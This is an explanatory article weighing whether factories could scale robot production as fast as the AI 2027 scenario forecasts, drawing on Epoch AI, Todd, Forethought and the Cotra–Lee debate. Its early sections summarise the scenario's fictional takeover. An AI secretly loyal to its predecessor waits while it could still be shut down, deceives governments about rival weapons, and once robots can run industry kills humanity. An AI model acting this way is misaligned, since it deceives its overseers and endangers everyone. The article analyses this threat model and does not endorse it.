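# Could factories scale as fast as AI 2027 says? The dispute over its robot economy

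## What AI 2027 says about robots and factories

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of the next few years of AI written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind.

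The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on policy at OpenAI, broke with the company in mid-2024 and then founded the group, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The other co-authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster. The five describe their goal as predictive accuracy, and they give dates and quantities for nearly everything.

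Most of AI 2027 is about software. Robots appear late, in a few paragraphs of each ending, but those paragraphs contain some of its boldest numbers. Within about a year of superintelligence, AI-run industry produces a million new robots a month. From then on, the robot economy (the AI-run factories, mines, power plants and robots that come to produce more of themselves) can double in size in about a year or less. AI 2027 puts the doubling time of today's human economy at about twenty years.

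AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, shows signs of working against its makers and a committee of company and government representatives votes on how to respond. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and Agent-4 stays in use for a while under tighter restrictions. The authors don't recommend either ending. They wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point.

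### The race ending

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 advises much of the US government. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it waits and gathers influence.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones (SEZs), where they waive ordinary regulation so that AI can plan and build industry. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, including on the details of building a factory. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes consumer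 goods and weapons. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million new robots a month, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that is one country's output or both countries' combined.

AI 2027 estimates that the zones' economy would double about once a year if they had to rely entirely on their own production. Because they can trade with the human economy, it actually doubles faster. According to a footnote, trade matters most at the start, when the robot economy is small, depends on outside shipments and can cannibalise the world's existing equipment. Later, it makes more of what it needs, and its needs exceed what humans could supply.

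In AI 2027, robots and factories have overcrowded the special economic zones by late 2029, and governments open new ones around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months it spreads around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, the AI in charge releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

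Robots make that last step possible. A superintelligence in a data centre needs people to keep the power stations running and replace broken chips, so it would not survive killing them early. Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also on Astral Codex Ten, that the faster hostile AIs automate the economy, the sooner they can "kill all humans without the lights going out". On this account, the speed of industrial automation largely determines how long humans remain necessary, and so how long they have to notice that something is wrong. The link is loose, because the AI in AI 2027 is unusually patient and waits longer than it has to in order to be surer of winning.

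### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 once the company's researchers have enough evidence against it, and builds a series of more transparent systems. By February 2028 one of them, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The United States and China also announce special economic zones in this branch, and here Kokotajlo and colleagues show some of their arithmetic.

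The US builds about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that buying and converting 10% of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by this point in the scenario, can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and it starts converting them. The design work goes at superhuman speed, so the bottleneck is the physical work of buying and assembling equipment, building the machines and moving them to where they are needed. AI 2027 still projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

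The slowdown ending's projection of a million robots a month is ten times what the car-plant calculation yields. At one robot per car, it would require converting the entire American car industry in four or five months, and AI 2027 does not say where the other 900,000 robots come from. It attributes the general speed to superintelligences directing the work from top to bottom, but in this ending superintelligence arrives only in April, with Safer-4. The slowdown ending therefore reaches superintelligence several months later than the race ending, yet projects a million robots a month about six months earlier. AI 2027 never reports that the factories hit this target, and by October 2028 it says only that robots and factories have continued to grow exponentially. It is fairer to judge AI 2027 by the race ending's date, which puts a million robots a month roughly a year after superintelligence.

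Nobody dies in this version. By May 2028 the zones are running and mostly make robots and industrial machinery. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, but there are too few to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets first choice of them. They raise the stakes between the two countries, and each country hands more and more over to its AIs because it fears the other's robot army. After a treaty in the summer, the same industrial base supplies the abundance of the 2030s.

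### What the authors count as a robot

AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month covers all the new kinds of machine, including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Many of the robots cannot move around at all, and AI 2027 says these would be better described as machine tools or laboratory equipment. One example it suggests is a metal 3D printer far more precise than today's. Many of the other robots are drones and missiles.

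How startling a million robots a month would be depends on what kind of robots they are. That rate is twelve million a year. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the world already makes about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) a year, but only about 570,000 robotic arms. If most of the million were small drones, it would be a modest extension of existing industry. If most were humanoids or large precision machines, nobody has come close to making that many. AI 2027 gives no breakdown, but it says that most of the robots are built to work in factories and on construction sites, which points to the harder case.

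### The first ramp and the doubling time

Two claims about speed run together in the story, and the evidence for one is of little use for the other.

The first is about a manufacturing ramp, the climb from a product's first units to mass production. In an appendix to the scenario, the ramp starts when AI designs robots that are better and cheaper than existing ones and converts existing factories to make them. This is much like the United States' conversion of car plants to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, but about five times as fast. At this stage, humans provide nearly everything the robots depend on, including the buildings, the power grid, the mines, the suppliers and the assembly labor.

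AI 2027's second claim is that once there are many robots, they will help build newer and more efficient factories and laboratories, which will make more and better robots, which will build the next round of factories. This continues until the robot economy across all the zones is as large as the human one. It then has to find its own raw materials and energy, and AI 2027 assumes that its factories will already have been making mining robots and solar panels. The doubling time is how long the whole system, including its power stations, takes to make a second copy of itself.

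A rapid initial rise in robot production is no evidence that robots can rapidly build more factories and robots. A phone maker can quickly go from nothing to a million handsets a month, but handsets don't help build handset factories. Conversely, the first factories might take five years to convert, and the resulting economy could still double every year afterwards. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes a similar distinction. Its first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work on instructions from AI. In the second, robots replace them in fully autonomous factories, and a third stage runs on nanotechnology. The zones of 2028 belong mostly to the first stage, while the one-year doubling is a claim about the second.

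Much of the plot depends on the loop in which robots build more robots and factories. AI 2027 says economic growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. Starting from a doubling every twenty years, that comes to one every seven or eight months, which fits its stated "about a year, shorter with trade". If robot output stood at a million a month at the end of 2028 and grew at either of those rates, the factories would have made something like thirty to fifty million more robots by mid-2030. That seems few for an economy that has filled special zones on every side, spread over the ocean and started on the icecaps. Either most of the growth is in things other than robots, such as factories and solar panels, or the doubling time has fallen well below the stated figure by then. The appendix allows for doublings in weeks or even hours eventually, so the second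 explanation may be the intended one.

### How sure the authors are, and what they have changed

AI 2027 does not claim much confidence in its forecasts. Its introduction says that much of the scenario is guesswork, and that everything after 2026 is less well grounded than what comes before, because by then AI's effects on the world have begun to compound. On the speed of factory conversion, it says, "Of course we are very uncertain." It compares forecasting the growth of a robot economy to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars. Alexander, one of the five authors, wrote in *My Takeaways* that he was sceptical of such fast automation, though he added that his co-authors had researched the question carefully and that he had only vague heuristics to set against their work.

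Since publication, the forecast dates for AI itself have moved later and then earlier again. In a November 2025 note on the scenario's home page, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

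Kokotajlo then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An August update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. The forecasts changed much more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. The scenario puts that milestone in September 2027. The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

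These updates deal with the automation of coding and research, not with factories. The robot timetable depends on when superintelligence arrives, so it moves when that date moves, but the interval between superintelligence and the robot economy remains as written in 2025.

Their only later work that covers physical growth at length is the AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a footnote, world output still grows about two-hundredfold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every sixteen months, even though governments severely limit robot production. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes growth reaching about 85% a year by 2032–33, with governments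 capping it at one doubling a year. That cap matches the authors' 2025 estimate of how fast superintelligence could expand the economy without outside trade, but the AIs behind the growth in *AI 2040* are at the level of top human experts, well short of superintelligence.

The later plan also keeps the zones but reverses their purpose. In AI 2027, governments create them to remove regulatory barriers, but in the later plan, as Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, they confine AI-driven growth to the zones so that every country can monitor it.

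## The authors' case for fast factory conversion

Kokotajlo and colleagues base their case in AI 2027 on the wartime conversion of car plants, not on an engineering plan for turning a car plant into a robot plant. Wartime governments also diverted raw materials from consumer goods and rerouted transport networks. The authors expect superintelligences to organise a similar conversion with the money, official backing and factories that a wartime government has. They expect the AIs' much better management to make the work about five times faster.

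The authors argue fairly persuasively that AI would get the resources. The fivefold figure is much shakier, and Kokotajlo himself calls it a guess.

### The wartime precedent

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gives the example of Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to near-unlimited money and government support, talented leaders, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories.

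Willow Run is an odd precedent for factory conversion, because Ford built a new plant there. It's still relevant because it shows how fast an experienced carmaker could set up a factory for an unfamiliar and complicated product, but it doesn't show how fast an existing production line can change over. Alexander also gives only the production rate the plant eventually reached. A plant that reaches a bomber an hour in its third year may have made very few in its first, and AI 2027 depends on what factories can do in about a year.

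Kokotajlo offered a more recent example in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, and he guessed that it made a few hundred a year when the war began. He also said that the computing power AI companies use for training has roughly tripled every year in peacetime. However, small drones are among the easier machines to build of those AI 2027 counts as robots, and tripling every year is slow by the scenario's standards, since a hundredfold increase would take more than four years.

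### Money, permission and factories

Superintelligences would need the talent, investment and factories that Ford had, and Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that they could get all three. They would have no shortage of talent, and investors would obviously fund them given the chance. OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined, so it could have bought Ford. In the scenario, factory owners need little persuading because they expect huge profits, and they compete to work with OpenBrain.

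Alexander expects governments to cooperate because of China. If full automation made an economy grow by 50% a year and a half-hearted version by 25%, a country that chose the slower course would see its rival's economy grow about 70% relative to its own in three years. He thinks no government would accept that for long. He adds that persuasion is a skill, and that superintelligences would be better at it than any human lobbyist.

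Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, was not sure that motive would be enough. She said companies leave plenty of profitable things undone because of regulation, lobbying and slow adoption of new technology. She asked how much this would slow the robot economy. "Enormously," Kokotajlo replied. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He expected the race with China to produce a wartime level of effort, and thought ordinary competition for profit would be a strong motive even without that race. International regulation could slow things down, but he did not expect any.

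If two rival powers both had superintelligence, wartime levels of spending would not be surprising. Speeding up factory conversion would be harder than funding it, because a company can acquire Ford quickly and still have to wait for new machinery.

### What the AIs would do in the factories

The authors expect close supervision to reduce the waiting. In AI 2027, AIs direct each worker in detail and stay on the phone with every supplier and potential supplier, tracking each part the factory needs or might need. Factories run around the clock with newly recruited workers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that with this supervision, even people who know nothing about construction could do the work.

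This would remove some delays, because new workers would need far less training and managers would hear about a late shipment before it stopped the line. It would help less where the delay is in a supplier's machinery, since advance notice of a four-month wait doesn't shorten it.

The AIs would also have to design the robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this would still take real-world experiments, but expect the AIs to need far fewer than human engineers do. The AIs would have excellent simulations, good methods for transferring what a robot learns in simulation to a physical machine, and data from the large robot fleets that Tesla and other companies were expected to have built by 2027. That last assumption looks optimistic for humanoids, since Epoch AI's figures imply that the world makes only about 17,000 a year.

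### Where the factor of five comes from

Kokotajlo explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours. He and his co-authors began with how fast economies have changed when political will was strong, as in the Second World War, and asked how much faster superintelligent managers could go. They had no data on such managers, so they looked at how much human managers differ. The best people at building up industry seem far better than very good ones, who are noticeably better than average. If human ability were close to a natural limit, the best would be bunched just below it. They aren't, so it is probably possible to be better than the best humans.

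By his rough estimate, if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. The authors guessed "maybe five times faster overall".

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sums up the scenario's claim as saying that if the bureaucrats of the 1940s could convert factories in three years, superintelligence can do it in one. That is a threefold speedup, while a fivefold speedup would cut the time to about seven months. Alexander accepts that a three-year wartime conversion may be the right comparison, but he doubts that superintelligence could cut it even to one year.

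The spread in human ability is decent evidence that ordinary managers could do better, but weaker evidence of how far anyone could outperform the people who ran the war economy. Alexander himself lists talented leadership among the reasons for Willow Run's speed, so the wartime figures already include some of the gain from exceptional managers.

There is also a limit to how much even perfect management can speed up a conversion. Suppose a fifth of the time goes on physical processes that no manager can shorten, such as machining a large casting or running a test until something wears out. Even if the AIs reduced the rest to nothing, the conversion would be only five times faster. If the fixed part is half, it would be at most twice as fast. The authors' estimate therefore holds only if at least four-fifths of the time a wartime conversion took was, in principle, avoidable.

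Kokotajlo replies to such objections that the estimate already includes the bottlenecks, because wartime planners faced them too and overcame them with time and effort. He argues that if superintelligence is generally faster at overcoming bottlenecks, the multiplier should also apply to those delays.

He has a point, because few delays are completely fixed. A good manager who faces a six-month wait for a machine tool might find a used one, redesign the part so that a simpler tool can make it, or pay the toolmaker to run a night shift. But his argument depends on physical delays shrinking in about the same proportion as delays in planning and coordination, which the sceptics dispute. It also depends on the bottlenecks in making robots being no worse than those in making bombers.

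Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if someone found a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence could not get around quickly. People had suggested shortages of particular minerals, and he had looked into some of these, though he couldn't remember which. None came close to being serious enough. Manufactured parts are a harder case for him, since Epoch AI estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes in robots' joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. In his discussion of the robot economy with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo doesn't go into particular components, factory tooling or how long hardware testing takes.

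### The comparisons with Musk

The argument relies heavily on Musk's companies as examples. Kokotajlo's main example in the interview was SpaceX, which he said had moved several times faster than its rivals. AI 2027 cites a claim by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that their scenario has almost a million superintelligences, each as far above Musk as Musk is above an ordinary construction manager, and thinking faster as well. They take Huang's statement with "a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

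They are right to discount it, partly because Huang's company sells chips for data centres. The two tasks also differ. A company building a data centre installs chips, cooling equipment and power supplies that other firms already know how to make in quantity. A converted car plant has to make something new, so its engineers must work out a production process, obtain the tools for it and find suppliers for parts that may never have been mass-produced. Musk's data centre shows how much time a determined manager can save on installation, but it is weak evidence of how long the equipment would have taken to make if nobody had been making it.

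Tesla is a closer comparison, because it mass-produces a complicated machine. Benjamin Todd notes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that Tesla can build a very large factory in about two years, and that in many years it slightly more than doubled its car output. If a superintelligence were twice as fast as Musk, as Kokotajlo supposes, a new factory would take about a year. That would take up AI 2027's entire interval between superintelligence and a million robots a month. AI 2027's timeline therefore depends on converting existing plants considerably faster than Tesla builds new ones.

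### How many robots a car plant could make

Alexander refers readers to Todd's essay, which estimates by weight how many robots factories could build. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 million tonnes. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If car plants switched to robots and produced only half as much by weight, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years under human direction, and guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record.

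In the slowdown ending, the car-plant calculation swaps one car for one robot, which gives only a tenth of the projected million robots a month. Todd's method, which converts by weight and then halves the result, may explain the gap. A hundred thousand cars at 1,500 kg weigh as much as 1.9 million robots at 80 kg, and half of that is about 940,000. With two-tonne cars and 100 kg robots, the result is exactly a million. The authors don't make this calculation in the scenario, but it produces nearly their full figure without converting any more plants.

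Weight may not be the right basis for converting car output to robot output. Much of a car's weight is in large, fairly simple pieces of metal. A humanoid has far more motors, bearings, gears and sensors per kilogram, and many of them need precise machining. If machine-hours limit a factory's output, and a robot needs as many of them as a car, each robot takes the place of one car and the plants make 100,000 robots a month. Todd's 50% allowance covers robots that take twice as much work per kilogram as cars, but for each robot to take as much work as a car, that figure would have to be about nineteen times.

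Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the components and materials in a robot are probably similar to those in a car. Both contain batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, but in very different proportions. Todd acknowledges this weakness. He asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be, and says another input, such as a particular type of sensor, might be the bottleneck.

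Maintenance would take a further share of the output. Todd assumes that a robot works day and night for three years and that annual repairs cost a third of its purchase price, so upkeep over its life costs about as much as the robot itself. This may be too low, since a car driven for twenty hours a day at 45 miles an hour would cover about a million miles in three years, and few engines would last that long. Replacement motors and gearboxes also have to come from the same suppliers that are trying to equip new robots. But early robots could be worth having even if they were slow or wore out after a year, as long as they helped to build their successors.

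Kokotajlo's numbers were once much higher than the scenario's. Responding to Todd in January 2025, three months before AI 2027 came out, he guessed that a wartime effort under human direction could increase humanoid production about tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. With superintelligence in charge, he thought the same increase would take about one year. He suggested that the AI might need a week to study the records of companies such as Tesla and Ford and plan how to refit existing factories. Six months later, those factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year. He defended the speed with another comparison involving Musk, saying that SpaceX seemed to go about five times faster than Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.

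A billion humanoids a year is about eighty times AI 2027's rate, and on Todd's figures making them would occupy every car plant in the world. Kokotajlo's evidence did not support that rate. From a brief look at the data, he thought that combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then roughly doubled each year. That is something like a hundredfold increase over five years, which would take humanoid production from 10,000 a year to about a million. To reach a billion, production would have to grow tenfold every year for all five years.

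The scenario's 12 million a year is much more modest and includes many machines besides humanoids, but it is still ambitious by the same test. If superintelligence compressed five years of wartime growth into one, humanoid output would reach about a million a year. Drones, vehicles and machine tools would have to supply the other 11 million, or factory output would have to grow more than five times as fast as it did in wartime.

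### How much AI-directed workers could produce

Forethought instead asks how much more people could produce if AI told them what to do. *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought labels a rough research note, combines three multipliers to estimate that physical output would increase about tenfold.

Better individual work contributes a factor of about two. Studies of workers within a single firm find that the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI coaching might bring most people up to that level. Better-run organisations contribute a factor of about three, because top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor of two comes from people who lose their office jobs and take up manual work, as they do in AI 2027's special economic zones. The three factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

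The multipliers probably overlap. Some firms are more productive because they hire better workers, so counting both gains in full counts part of the improvement twice. Others have newer machines, which AI advice cannot supply. Doubling the number of manual workers will not double output unless they have enough equipment and materials. Forethought also allows that AI might push performance beyond that of today's best workers, which could offset some of these losses.

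Even a full tenfold gain would not by itself justify AI 2027's schedule, because it is a one-time rise in how much people can produce. A factory that makes ten times as much once running may still take a long time to start. In a version of the note for an online forum, Forethought expects the increase to arrive "within a few years", whereas AI 2027's schedule allows about one year.

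## The objection that factories, parts and testing take longer

Someone can believe that superintelligences would be superb designers and managers and still doubt AI 2027's schedule. Builders have to put up a factory or clear out an old one. Suppliers have to make gears and motors, often on machine tools they must first order. Engineers have to run new hardware until it breaks to learn how long it lasts. These steps take time even when nobody makes a mistake, and more intelligence doesn't obviously shorten them.

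Epoch AI has made numerical estimates for the factories and parts. There is much less evidence about testing, where the argument is mostly about how good a robot's body has to be.

### Hands, motors and testing

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually predict rapid progress in robotics soon after, and Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* complains that none of them specify what has to be solved. Part of the problem is that there is no stock of movement data comparable to the enormous amount of text that language models learn from. Google once had a room of robot arms practising around the clock to collect such data, but closed it. AI researchers could write better learning algorithms and build better simulations, but they would still have to check the results on physical robots, which costs far more than checking a change to a language model.

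The magazine argues that even with perfect software, robots could not do everything people do, because their hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, marketed as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can hold 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, has 94. Electric motors also produce little turning force for their weight, and they get worse as they shrink towards the size of a finger joint.

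ARIA, a British research agency, is funding possible solutions, including a pressure-sensitive skin, several kinds of artificial muscle and an arrangement of magnets that would replace a gearbox. Inference Magazine expects AI to be very useful for suggesting materials and layouts, but it considers simulation an imperfect substitute for testing a material through a month of intense use.

If every redesign ended with such a month-long wear test, engineers could fit at most twelve rounds into a year, even if designing and building the prototypes took no time. They could test hundreds of variants side by side to learn more from each round, and the magazine accepts that good AI would need fewer rounds. The amount of testing also depends on how much the new robots differ from existing ones. A factory making roughly today's designs could start soon. AI 2027 is more ambitious, because its slowdown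 ending has robots about as dexterous as people by May 2028.

Nobody seems to have worked out how long a large number of AIs would need to develop a hand that good. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for this kind of estimate, in which someone picks a specific technology, states what the AIs can do, and calculates how long they would take to develop it. Epoch could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's work on solar power.

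A reader commenting below the Inference Magazine essay argues that a superintelligence could avoid much of this by piloting existing robots instead of doing years of research on robot learning. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, and the commenter expects a superintelligence to be at least as good at it. The commenter remembers a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table.

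This is a good answer to the data problem but a partial answer to the hardware problem, because no pilot can lift 20 kg with a hand that holds 4 kg, or feel what the hand has no sensors to detect. But if a person can do housework through a robot's clumsy hands, the hardware can do more than its usual software allows. Piloting cannot increase the number of robots, so if existing designs became useful overnight, there would be too few robots to pilot.

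### Bodies or brains

Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI disagree about whether poor hardware or poor software is holding robots back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk, they discussed a later milestone than a million robots a month: AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years.

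Lee is sceptical because he has seen working robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as he can tell, they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. A humanoid robot is much harder to build and maintain, and Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

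The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise thinks that large-scale deployment is "orders of magnitude harder" than building a first working version. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, similarly calls building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up supply chains "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot was explaining its own success, though, and had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026.

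Lee worries especially about robots that have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Durability matters because making a million robots a month would eventually keep 36 million in service if each lasted three years, but fewer than 250,000 if each lasted only a week.

Cotra answers that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. She expects companies to be making robot bodies in growing numbers already by the time AI can run them well. She also asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work under an AI's direction. Lee agreed that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, not thousands, and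 he hoped they would refuse.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would train AIs on that work because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could learn unfamiliar tasks by experimenting. The problem is smaller in AI 2027's first year of robot production, when the experienced workers are still there and the AIs can ask them.

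People do much of the work in the special economic zones of 2028, so Lee's concession about AI-directed people is more relevant to that first year than his fifty-year median is. His doubts apply more to 2030, when the AI in the race ending kills the workforce and robots have to do every remaining job. He also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong.

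### Production in 2025 and 2026

The number is rising rapidly, though from almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The firm's latest count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, about as many as Epoch AI estimates were made in all of 2025.

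Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary a lot. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure for the first half of the year that is nearly twice Counterpoint's, even though it covers only Chinese shipments.

The rise Lee said would change his mind has begun, but most of these robots don't do the kind of work AI 2027 needs. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Only about 4,000 went into industrial work, with 13% of shipments going to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

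Ordinary market forecasts remain far below the scenario. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone by then, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), which adds that the bank has repeatedly raised its forecasts. These forecasts don't show how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs.

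### Epoch AI's estimate

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI assumed that robots' abilities improve so much that demand becomes almost unlimited and money stops being a constraint. It then estimated robot production in two ways, from past demand shocks and from the factories and parts that robots require.

The historical comparison first measures how much demand shocks sped up growth in output. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. Epoch assumes that humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and by then is doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. A demand shock at that point would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at those rates, production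 would reach Epoch's first range of roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The assumed starting point looks reasonable so far. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about 64,000, so production would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

New and converted factories take months or years to start production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch thinks six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an existing one is more attractive there. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Epoch estimates that a full refit in the United States takes six to ten months. At that speed, a first wave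 of conversions would take most of AI 2027's year before the plants made many robots.

The number of factories is less of a problem. Epoch calculates that making ten million humanoids a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The calculation is based on Agility's RoboFab factory, where the company aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch assumes it will make 60% of that, or 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 or so vehicles per square foot that car factories make.

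By that measure, a converted car plant would make about one humanoid for every car it used to make. That supports the scenario's one-for-one swap of cars for robots and counts against Todd's conversion by weight. The evidence is weak, though, because RoboFab currently makes no more than about 500 humanoids a year.

Parts are a harder limit. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Epoch's typical design includes six planetary reducers, in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. More elaborate hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand,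 and Epoch thinks that if it were widely copied, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

But suppliers can expand. Reducers are made to tolerances of micrometres, far looser than those for computer chips, and don't require clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing aggressively and accepting low margins. Epoch considers it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, and a 30-fold increase would support 15 million humanoids a year.

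After accounting for both factories and parts, Epoch lowers its historical range somewhat. For the end of 2030, three years after the shock, it considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Exceeding 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

These figures assume ordinary human managers, engineers and workers throughout, and mostly leave out robots that build more robots. AI 2027 relies on superintelligent managers from the start and on robot labour later, so Epoch's study gives a baseline for the scenario but cannot refute it. Up to the first million robots a month, leaving out superintelligent managers matters more than leaving out robot labour. Epoch expects robots to speed up production noticeably only after the first few waves, when there are enough of them to help.

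### From 200,000 a year to 12 million

If all of AI 2027's robots were humanoids, building its 12 million a year would take 24 times the current supply of reducers. Other parts would also run short. By Epoch AI's figures, the current supply of torque sensors is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million, though Epoch warns that it has probably underestimated the supply of these parts.

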